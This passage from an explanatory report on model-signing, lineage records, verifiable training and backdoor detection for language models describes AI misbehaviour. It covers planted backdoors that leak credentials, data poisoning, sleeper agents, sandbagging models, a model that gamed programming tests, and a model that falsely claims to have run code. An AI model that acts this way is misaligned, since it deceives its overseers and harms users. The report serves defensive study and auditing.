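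They say their method cuts the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. That is plausible, since the connection they describe carries 32 gigabytes a second and could deliver the model to the GPU in about three seconds. Their claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte can hold only for data already in the GPU's memory, because delivering one gigabyte over that connection takes about 31 milliseconds. The design would also have the hardware attest that the check ran correctly, but this depends on future Intel technology.

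Both designs improve security as well as speed. If the CPU checks the file and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker can change the weights between the two steps. Hashing the weights in the GPU's memory detects such a change, though it can't by itself prove to a remote customer which model is running.

### Which hubs and developers sign

NVIDIA has adopted model signing most extensively. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in the company's NGC Catalog since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature, and NVIDIA signs each version separately. IBM signs its Granite models with tools from the same project.

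Google's hub Kaggle has tried a different approach, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). When a publisher uploads a model in the usual way, Kaggle automatically signs it under the publisher's Kaggle identity and displays a "signed" label. *Case Study* says that Kaggle has integrated OMS but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it is weak evidence of routine use.

Automatic signing would bring in many publishers who would never manage a key. It also protects less, because the signature only covers the model from upload onward. If malware altered the model on the publisher's computer, Kaggle would sign the altered version. Because the hub both confirms the publisher's identity and stores the files, an intruder with enough control of the hub could sign a false model in anyone's name. The public log would record this, but the publisher would have to notice the entry.

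Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, lets publishers sign individual changes to a repository with their own keys. Signing is optional, and most users download models without checking any signature. The signatures on NVIDIA's models also protect only the users who check them.

### Version records and parents

A name like "Larch 1.0" is a poor identifier because anybody can give it to a different set of files. The company should use the hash of the signed manifest as the version's fixed identifier and keep the name for convenience. It then signs a record that ties this identifier to everything needed to investigate the version later:

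- the weights, tokenizer and chat template, through the manifest itself
- the training data, through the root of each dataset's hash tree
- the code, through the hash of the package the build system produced
- the configuration, including the reward models and any compression settings
- the evaluation results, with the date and version of each test

The company needs to record evaluation results in separate signed statements that refer to Larch's identifier, because it will keep testing the model after release. If the results were part of the hashed files, every new test would create a new version of an unchanged model.

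Whoever fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model should give the result a new signed record that names its parent by hash. Larch's family might look like this:

| Version | Parent | What changed | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch 1.0 | Last reinforcement-learning checkpoint | Nothing; approved for release | Larch's company |
| Larch 1.0, 8-bit | Larch 1.0 | Compression by the company | Larch's company |
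| Larch 1.0, 4-bit | Larch 1.0 | Compression by the contractor | Contractor and Larch's company |
| Larch Legal | Larch 1.0, 4-bit | Fine-tuning on contracts | A law firm |
| Larch Legal-Medical | Larch Legal and a medical version of Larch | Merging, which combines the weights of two models | A hobbyist |

If the law firm finds a backdoor in Larch Legal, it can test the parent for the same behaviour. If the parent is clean, the fault probably arose in fine-tuning. If the company discovers that Larch 1.0 was poisoned, it can search the records for every version descended from it, though it will miss those whose makers kept no record.

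A child model inherits only its parent's lineage, so it needs its own tests and its own signature. Larch 1.0's test results don't apply to the 4-bit version or to Larch Legal, because the changes made to produce either one could have weakened the safeguards.

CoSAI describes three levels of adoption: signing the files, chaining signatures between parent and child, and adding structured claims that software can check against a company's rules. A hospital could then have its servers automatically refuse any model without a signed safety test. In practice, a chain often includes someone who works at a lower level or doesn't sign at all. The company that receives such a model should record where the signatures stop, because it has no proof of what happened before that point.

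### Moving names, withdrawals and rollback

Suppose customers of the hosted service can ask for "larch-1.0" or "larch-latest". The first name is pinned, meaning the company promises never to change the model behind it. The second moves to each new release. A moving name gives customers security fixes without any work, but the tests a bank ran on Monday may not apply to the model it uses on Tuesday. A bank with strict testing rules should pin its version and move to a new one only after testing it.

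People who download a model from Hugging Face can request the repository's current files or a particular revision by its identifier. Requesting a particular revision is much safer in an automated system, where nobody would notice if the publisher, or an intruder with the publisher's password, replaced the files.

For every moving name, the company should log which hash it pointed to and when. Otherwise an investigator who learns that Larch gave bad advice on 12 October can't tell which version gave it. Customers of a hosted service cannot hash the files, so they have to test in other ways whether a pinned name still points to the same version.

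A developer can't take back a signature, so to withdraw a bad version it has to publish a signed revocation notice, and recipients' software has to check for such notices before loading a model. If Larch 1.0 turns out to contain a backdoor, the company revokes that version and warns everyone who built on it. If a thief stole the signing key on 5 October, the company revokes the key, and signatures with an outside timestamp from before that date remain valid. Without outside timestamps, the thief could backdate new signatures, so nobody could trust any signature from that key. In either case, copies that people have already downloaded will keep running.

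A company that wants to roll back to an earlier version after a withdrawal needs to have kept that version, verified its hash recently and learned when the tampering began. If someone poisoned the data in March, going back from September's checkpoint to August's would not remove the effects of the poisoning. Rolling back also removes any safety fixes made since the earlier version.

A malicious hub could also exploit rollback by handing out an old version of a model with a known flaw, whose signature would still be valid. CoSAI says signing completely eliminates the risk that such a hub could alter a model, but that does not cover rollback. To prevent rollback, the developer can publish a signed statement that names the current version and expires after, say, a week. A recipient who sees an expired statement, or a version older than the one it names, knows that something is wrong.

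The company should keep every record and signature for as long as anyone may be using the model or its descendants. These take up very little space, but 500 checkpoints at a terabyte each would fill 500 terabytes. The company could keep all the released versions, the checkpoints at the end of each training stage and a regular sample of the others. It should choose the sample in advance, so that nobody can delete a checkpoint that reveals a problem and claim the deletion was routine.

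### Bills of materials and signed provenance

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company with these lists can quickly find which of its products contain that component.

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. Its entry for a model can include a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations, and can name the models it derives from. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and began as a way to track software licences. Since version 3.0, released in 2024, it has had separate sections for AI models and datasets, with links that can show, for example, which dataset a developer used to train a model. CoSAI points out that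 SPDX is an international standard, although the ISO text it cites dates from 2021, before SPDX had those sections.

For Larch, either format would do. The company's choice should depend mostly on which one its customers' software can read.

Signed provenance records the steps that produced a file and the hashes of the inputs, and ideally the machine that did the work writes it automatically. A bill of materials may contain some of the same facts, but people often compile it afterwards from documents and memory. Larch's contractor could compress a modified copy and still list "Larch 1.0" as the parent of the 4-bit version. Signing the list would show only that the contractor stood by it. If an isolated build machine had signed a record of the file it read, the hash would reveal the substitution. *Sentry* raises the same problem with the model cards on Hugging Face, which may give hashes and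 expected results but no sure way to verify them.

A company needs both a bill of materials, which is easier to search, and signed provenance, which is harder to fake. It can put the hash of each provenance record in the bill of materials so that a reader can trace an ingredient to the evidence for it. OMS doesn't yet combine them. Maruseac and colleagues say the project plans to add details such as training-data sources and hardware to the signed file.

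### Models that arrive without a signature

On 16 October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint advice for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the main recommendation on tampering is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should use a signature to confirm that it received the file the developer published before testing what the model does. If there is no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

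Two recent attacks support this order. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model leaked a project's credentials when it ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. Behavioural tests could easily miss either backdoor, but comparing the model files with the original developer's signed hashes would expose both.

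Recording an open risk doesn't reduce it, so the company can also ask the developer for the hashes through a separate channel or compare copies from several sources, though these may all come from the same bad copy. It can also sign the files itself on arrival, which lets it detect later changes inside the company and confirm which copy it tested, but not detect earlier tampering. If the model's origin is still unproven, the sensible response is to limit what it can access, because a model that summarises public news can do far less harm than one with access to a project's credentials.

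The two companies' advice has since contributed to testing tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of evaluations and safety training methods developed with Microsoft, on 1 December. These tools address how a model behaves, so a good score doesn't resolve the open risk about where the file came from.

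When records are missing, the weights themselves offer clues about a model's ancestry. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their configurations, which settles many cases without loading any weights. For the rest, it combines five measurements:

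- how the number lists that represent different words relate to one another
- how large those lists are, which partly reflects how common each word was in training
- the values in the small layers that keep signals within a steady range, which fine-tuning barely changes
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- how closely a sample of weights from matching layers agrees, which is hardly at all for models trained separately

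The kit leaves the tokenizer out of the score because unrelated models often share one. Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it classified 96.4% correctly. It recognised every pair in which one model was an ordinary fine-tuned or compressed version of the other. Judging by Cisco's figures, it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. The errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary.

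The kit can also compare one model with a database of about 150 known base models. If it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 56 in these searches too, each search would produce between two and three false matches on average. The real rate may well be lower, since Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, but a single match would still only give an investigator a lead and wouldn't prove that one model descends from the other.

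A high score can even mislead someone worried about tampering. A backdoored copy of Qwen with 0.02% of its weights changed would look almost identical to the original, and the kit would correctly report that the two are related. The kit can expose a publisher who falsely claims to have trained a model from scratch, but only a trusted hash can show whether a model that looks like Qwen is the one Alibaba released.

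## Checking that the recorded training produced the model

By the end of Larch's training, the company has signed the root of the dataset's hash tree and the final checkpoint. Neither signature shows that training on that dataset produced that checkpoint. An insider could have slipped 250 extra documents into the run, and both signatures would still be valid. The training job's log should reveal the extra documents, but an outsider has to trust that the company's machines recorded the run accurately.

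To check that the recorded training produced the model, an outsider can ask the developer to train it on a neutral platform, use hardware that signs a record of the software it runs, allow part of the training to be repeated, or provide a mathematical proof. Repeating all of the training would not work as a check, because it would cost too much and usually produce different weights, as Aguirre and Millet note in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024), a report by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security.

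### Training on a neutral platform

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that independently records how it trains models. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. A worker machine loads them into a container, an isolated software environment, and trains the model there while recording the software versions and settings. It then hashes every input and output, puts the hashes in an in-toto statement, and signs both that statement and a bill of materials. Anyone with the service's public key can check whether a given dataset and model match the record.

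The worker runs only training programs that the service's operators have vetted, which so far cover classification and regression with Google's TensorFlow library. If engineers could run their own programs, they could load unlisted data, replace the finished weights or falsify the record before the platform signed it.

Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, though these were small jobs on one consumer machine. Hashing Larch's files would take much longer, but still very little time compared with seven months of training. The main drawback is that engineers would have less freedom to change how they train. Priya's switch to a new reward model might count as a change of settings, but a new training method would have to wait until the operators had vetted it. Leading developers would find this hard to accept because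 they change their training code constantly.

The record is only as trustworthy as the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. If Larch's company ran the platform, the signed records would still help it catch tampering by an ordinary employee, but outsiders would again have to trust the company. An attacker who broke out of the container or stole the signing key could also produce false records.

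### Isolated execution and remote attestation

Hardware can reduce the trust that outsiders place in an operator. Some processors can run a program in isolation by encrypting its memory with a key that even the machine's administrator can't read. This protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Remote attestation then tells a distant verifier which program is inside it:

1. As the protected area starts, the processor hashes the software that loads there, including the training program.
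2. The processor keeps these hashes where software can add to them but can't erase them.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
4. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a private key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
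6. The training program hashes its data and the finished weights, then signs them with a key created inside the protected area. The attestation includes the matching public key, which links the weights to the program.

A large model trains on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered this since the H100. Each GPU has its own key, attests to its own firmware, and exchanges encrypted data with the protected area on the main processor. A verifier has to check the attestations from both the GPU and the main processor, and confirm that the two are connected to each other. Larch's run would need this for thousands of GPUs, with protected links between them.

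Aguirre and Millet built a simpler system, AICert, which uses a Trusted Platform Module. This security chip, found on the motherboard of most servers, records hashes of the firmware and system files as the machine starts. AICert ties those hashes to the training data, the procedure and the final weights. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data, and no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet say a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, but they also say the project had yet to address poisoned data and models. AICert can show that the recorded procedure ran on the recorded data, but that data may contain a backdoor.

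Since 2025, physical attacks have weakened the case for relying on attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns reveal information about the data. The researchers recovered secret keys from protected areas on both Intel and AMD machines, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Someone with an attestation key can sign a false attestation for a program running without protection. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, because the verifier relies on the main processor's attestation as well as the GPU's.

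Two other attacks published that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory, and the Battering RAM device cost about $50. Intel and AMD responded that they don't promise their products will withstand physical attacks of this kind.

All three attacks require physical access to the machine. Hardware attestation therefore remains useful to Larch's company against a remote intruder or an administrator who can't enter the data centre. It gives an outsider much less assurance about a company that owns its data centre, because that company can open its own servers. The outsider would also need evidence of who had physical access, such as from inspections and tamper-evident seals.

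### Proof-of-learning and training transcripts

A verifier can repeat part of the training instead of relying on the developer's hardware. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a hash of the data and a list of the examples used in each step. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next and measures how far the result is from the saved weights. The segment passes if the distance is below a chosen threshold. The verifier also tests whether the initial weights look like random draws from the stated distribution. A trainer who started from an existing model must also supply a proof for that model.

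To save time, the verifier repeats only the training segments with the largest changes in weights. Genuine training steps tend to be small, but someone inventing a history for a stolen model may need a large change to reach its final weights.

This version of proof-of-learning is now mostly of historical interest because it is too easy to fool. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that a cheat who knows the selection rule can control which segments the verifier repeats. A cheat can also exploit the threshold, because it has to allow for honest rounding differences and nobody has a precise model of how these grow during training. Fang and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for relying on settings that let a model differ by 10% after 100 steps, when a careful verifier would use shorter segments and a tighter threshold. Their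 own attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation the earlier one needed. They conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how deep learning works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a secure and scalable version as unsolved.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes ways to check which data the trainer used, rather than how much work the trainer did. The trainer supplies a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier can repeat segments of the training, and can also test the checkpoints, because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text listed immediately before it, the trainer probably used something else. This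 test takes little compute because it only requires running the model. But Donaghy and colleagues object that checks of this kind can miss a backdoor, since a few examples may be enough to plant one.

### Repeating 20 of Larch's 1,000 segments

Suppose the company divides Larch's pre-training into 1,000 segments and a verifier repeats 20 of them exactly, using about 2% of the compute of the full run. If somebody altered one segment, the verifier has a 2% chance of catching it. If they altered 50, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The verifier would need to repeat nearly 60 segments to raise that chance to 95%, and 950 to have the same chance of catching a single altered segment.

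This is a serious weakness because an attacker may need only one segment. With a billion documents in total, each segment contains about a million, so 250 poisoned ones easily fit in one segment. A model swap can also affect just one segment, if the attacker replaces the checkpoint at its end. The verifier can detect many swaps without repeating any training, by comparing the hash one job logged when it saved a checkpoint with the hash the next job logged when it loaded it. The verifier should also always repeat the last few segments, because later clean training may weaken a backdoor planted early.

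The company should commit to all the checkpoints, data and settings by publishing a single hash of them before the verifier randomly chooses which training segments to repeat. Otherwise, the company could tamper with the segments it knows won't be repeated, or prepare clean versions of the chosen ones after hearing the choice.

The random numbers must come from a source the company can't influence. If they were derived from the published hash, the company could make trivial changes to its records until none of the altered segments was chosen. With 50 altered segments, this would take about three attempts on average. Using a public lottery draw held after the commitment would prevent this. If the company says that a chosen checkpoint is missing, the verifier should count that segment as a failure.

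The company has to keep every checkpoint until the verifier has chosen which segments to repeat. Repeating a segment requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights. For many models, this state consists of two extra numbers per weight, used to calculate how far to adjust that weight. If Larch's 500 billion weights take up one terabyte and the extra numbers have 32 bits each, a full checkpoint takes up five terabytes, and all the checkpoints together take up about five petabytes. Once the verifier has chosen, the company can delete the checkpoints it doesn't need for other purposes.

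### Getting the same result on different machines

The 2% and 64% figures assume that the verifier can recognise every altered segment. If rerunning a segment doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, 250 extra documents among a million may change them by less than ordinary rounding does. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training on two types of GPU can produce models with similar overall accuracy but very different predictions. It proposes rounding the intermediate results and recording the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) notes that this record takes up a lot of storage.

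The model OPEN-1B is the most complete demonstration so far of repeating a training run exactly. Donaghy and colleagues forced every sum into a fixed order, but they also had to control the random numbers and the order of the training data. Different processors produce different random numbers from the same seed, so the team calculated each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Ordinary software changes the order of the data when the number of machines changes, so the team set one order for all the data before dividing it among the machines.

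They trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the training state at every step. When engineering problems forced them to restart from earlier checkpoints, they checked each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes.

Anyone can repeat a training step on a single machine. At the reported speeds, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step but more than two years for the whole run, so the proposal is for many volunteers to check different steps. If they covered every step, they would check any step an attacker had altered, which a small sample could miss. However, the volunteers would all use the same proprietary library of mathematical operations, and a flaw in it could affect the original run and every repeat in the same way. The demonstration also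 covers only pre-training.

Badash and colleagues make the auditor's computer imitate the GPU, without changing the training software. In their example, a short sum whose exact answer is 0.002 comes out as 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0 on an L40S, because the two chips add and round differently. Their system feeds a GPU chosen numbers to work out the order in which the GPU adds, how many digits it keeps and when it rounds. The system then follows the same rules on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every matrix multiplication they tested, including some with 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, on three families of NVIDIA chips and in three number formats.

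This adds almost no computation for the developer, but the auditor has to work on a much slower processor and must know which GPU the developer used. Badash and colleagues tested matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, but not a full training run. For Larch, the cheapest solution is probably for the auditor to rent the same type of GPU and run the same software in a mode that fixes the order of operations.

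### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. To prove a training step, the company expresses the step as equations, including the model's predictions, its errors and the resulting change to every weight. It commits to its data and weights, which stay hidden from the verifier, then generates a proof that they satisfy the equations. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the step. But the verifier needs to know the training procedure, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes is often a trade secret.

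Generating the proof takes most of the computation. The same review reports that the zkDL system needs less than a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million weights, using 64 examples. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one update of Larch would take up to 14 hours, and training Larch would require a great many updates, each using far more data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite about 15 minutes per training step for another system, Kaizen, on VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. They say that proving the full training of a modern language model would take too much computation to be practical.

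Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the original weights stay fixed and the company trains only a small adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to LoRA, a popular way of doing this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 seconds per step for one adapter and 31.2 seconds for another twice the size. At those speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 or 87 hours. Combining 10,000 proofs into a single certificate took another nine minutes on four GPUs. This could be practical for a valuable adapter, but it would not prove anything about how the original model was trained.

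Despite its title, *zkLLMPoT* proves a model's test score rather than its training. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how the checkpoint scored on them. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These models are much larger than zkDL's, but the proof doesn't show which data the developer used. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

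Rounding is a general problem for these proofs, since they normally use exact whole-number arithmetic and training does not. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method in which both parties calculate approximately. The verifier accepts an answer within a small distance of the exact result and almost always rejects one beyond a larger distance. Each check needs some tolerance, and a cheat could use a little of it at every step, so the method sets the tolerances by working backwards from the final check. This prevents a large error from gradually disappearing. The result is theoretical, with no training experiments. A verifier who applied it to training would still have to ask whether a backdoor could fit within the permitted error.

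### Which method to use for Larch

| Method | What a successful check shows | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral platform (AIBoMGen) | An approved program turned the recorded inputs into these weights | The platform's operator, software and signing key | About 0.4 seconds per small job; no custom training code | Small TensorFlow models |
| Hardware attestation (AICert) | Identified software turned the recorded inputs into these weights | The chip's maker and everyone with physical access | Suitable hardware on every machine | Fine-tuning only |
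| Exact repetition (OPEN-1B) | The repeated steps produce the recorded weights | The replay software and the random choice of steps | About five times the normal training cost, plus the repeats | 1.6 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkDL) | The committed data and procedure produce the committed weights | The cryptography and the equations that describe training | Under a second per update of a small network; prohibitive for large ones | 10 million weights |

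For a model of Larch's size, the company could combine signed records from its own build system with hardware attestation, and let an outside auditor repeat randomly chosen segments of training on the same type of GPU. The records and attestation would cover every segment but depend on the company's honesty and physical security, so the auditor's repeats would check a sample without relying on either. For stronger evidence, the company could pay to have every step of the shorter post-training stages repeated exactly. During reinforcement learning, it would also have to save Larch's answers and their scores so that the auditor could repeat the updates without generating new answers.

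All four methods would pass a model whose developer trained it on poisoned data exactly as recorded, because they check only that the training matched the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their platform can't detect a dataset that is valid in form but malicious in content. The methods would also miss a hidden preference in an approved reward model. But if every step matches the record and somebody later finds a backdoor in Larch, the cause must be in the recorded data, code, settings or starting weights, and an investigator can examine each of them.

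## Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour

Accurate records and a valid signature don't rule out poisoned data, so the company also has to examine Larch itself for behaviour that nobody approved.

Finding hidden behaviour doesn't prove tampering. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied two ordinary open-weight models with habits that a short test can miss. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. The paper describes both habits as naturally occurring. If the company found something similar in Larch, it would need its training records to determine whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

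Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because it activates only when a prompt contains its trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger by chance, a set of 100,000 test prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. Guessing a long trigger is also impractical. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 4,500 years.

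Testers therefore use several other methods, which fail in different ways. Some involve reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

| Test | Access the tester needs | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of checkpoints | Saved checkpoints | Changes that training was meant to make | A backdoor already present in both checkpoints |
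| Comparison with a trusted parent | Both models | Side effects of compression or fine-tuning | Anything wrong with the parent |
| Behavioural audit | Ability to send prompts | Odd but harmless habits | Behaviour with a narrow trigger |
| Trigger search | Weights | Other text the model has memorised | Triggers that are topics or situations |
| Activation probe | Activations, and examples to train the probe | Unusual style | Backdoors unlike the examples; triggers absent from the test prompts |
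| Limited fine-tuning | Ability to train a copy, and something to compare it with | Behaviour that any model learns easily | Behaviour that nobody thought to check |

### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests on every checkpoint, including those saved partway through post-training. If a suspicious behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, the company only has to search the data and code it used in between.

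Testers can compare activations as well as answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than it could by questioning the model. However, those models had learned one narrow subject, which leaves a small and readable trace. Larch's post-training covers thousands of subjects at once, so an attacker's contribution would be harder to pick out.

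Testers can compare a model with its parent in the same way. The company can give Larch 1.0 and the contractor's 4-bit version the same prompts and investigate any difference too large to come from compression. The law firm would expect Larch Legal to answer differently from its parent about contracts, but not about elections.

A model can behave harmfully even if the model it was adapted from passed its tests. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes poisoned image models that mostly passed six published defences, because the harmful behaviour stayed dormant until a user adapted the model to a new task. Two of the defences rated every poisoned model clean. This is another reason for the law firm to test Larch Legal itself.

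### Behavioural audits and auditing games

In a behavioural audit, people or AI agents question a model in many situations and look for patterns in its answers. Researchers measure how well this works with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and another team, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the way training scores answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams discovered it. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the researchers had worked hard to make the objective difficult to find. The result is encouraging, but the game included no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

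Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added such decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding ability during a test. One team prepared two sandbaggers and three harmless models that could have distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. Calling all five harmless would have got three right. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, the auditors got two right.

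AuditBench tests auditing methods on a much larger scale. It has 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model does not disclose when asked directly. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

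Those rates would look worse in a real audit, where an auditor with ten suspicions might have to investigate nine false ones to find one that is real. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. One tool, meant to make models more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because the models often admitted to misconduct they weren't prone to. But a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

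Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't interpret it correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. A tool that reads activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Banerjee and Aarne consider questioning alone inadequate, and say that methods with access to the weights can often find backdoors that questioning misses. In AuditBench, however, the best tools didn't look inside the model. This difference probably arises because most of AuditBench's behaviours appear in some fairly ordinary conversation, while a narrow backdoor does not. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, behavioural audits missed the planted loyalty when auditors did not know whom it served, but screening the training data revealed poisoned examples. An auditor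 should therefore ask for the training data as well as the model.

### Searching for trigger phrases

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing in advance what they are or what they do. It depends on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily, often including the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

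1. It prompts the model with the markers that normally structure a conversation and collects what the model writes.
2. It picks out short pieces of text that might be triggers.
3. It puts each piece into prompts and measures two effects. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes one particular answer far more likely than any other.
4. It ranks the candidates for a person to examine.

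Searching for a trigger is easier because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. If the first four letters of a ten-letter trigger were enough, a tester would have to try at most 456,976 combinations, which would take less than eight minutes at 1,000 a second.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. Insecure code can take many forms, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models backdoored to write it. Since the scanner needs the weights, outsiders could use it on Larch's 4-bit download but not on the hosted version. Larch is more than 30 times as large as the largest model Microsoft tested.

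A trigger can also be a topic, with no fixed wording to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short passages with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor. Their own scoring method ranked this passage second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An investigator who read the top three would have had a clue to the subject but would still have had to find the trigger.

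### Probes of internal activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a number learned from examples, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested probes on "sleeper agents", models in which the company had planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random prompt on which the model is about to misbehave than to a random harmless one. The researchers had trained some of the probes only on generic pairs of examples that did not contain the trigger. The paper calls the result promising but warns that the signal may be absent from other kinds of model, or from a backdoor designed with the probe in mind.

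A probe of this kind reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for checking one before release. Even a good probe might wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests. If Larch receives a million of these a day, somebody has to deal with 10,000 false alarms each day.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the inner workings of backdoored models with 1 and 8 billion weights, in which a fixed trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch of language. An engineer who disabled the feature that most clearly indicated a backdoor might therefore leave the backdoor working. The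 researchers also knew the triggers beforehand, which Larch's testers would not.

In the sandbagging game, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks and worked better than questioning. However, they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the auditors found it hard to tell which readings to trust.

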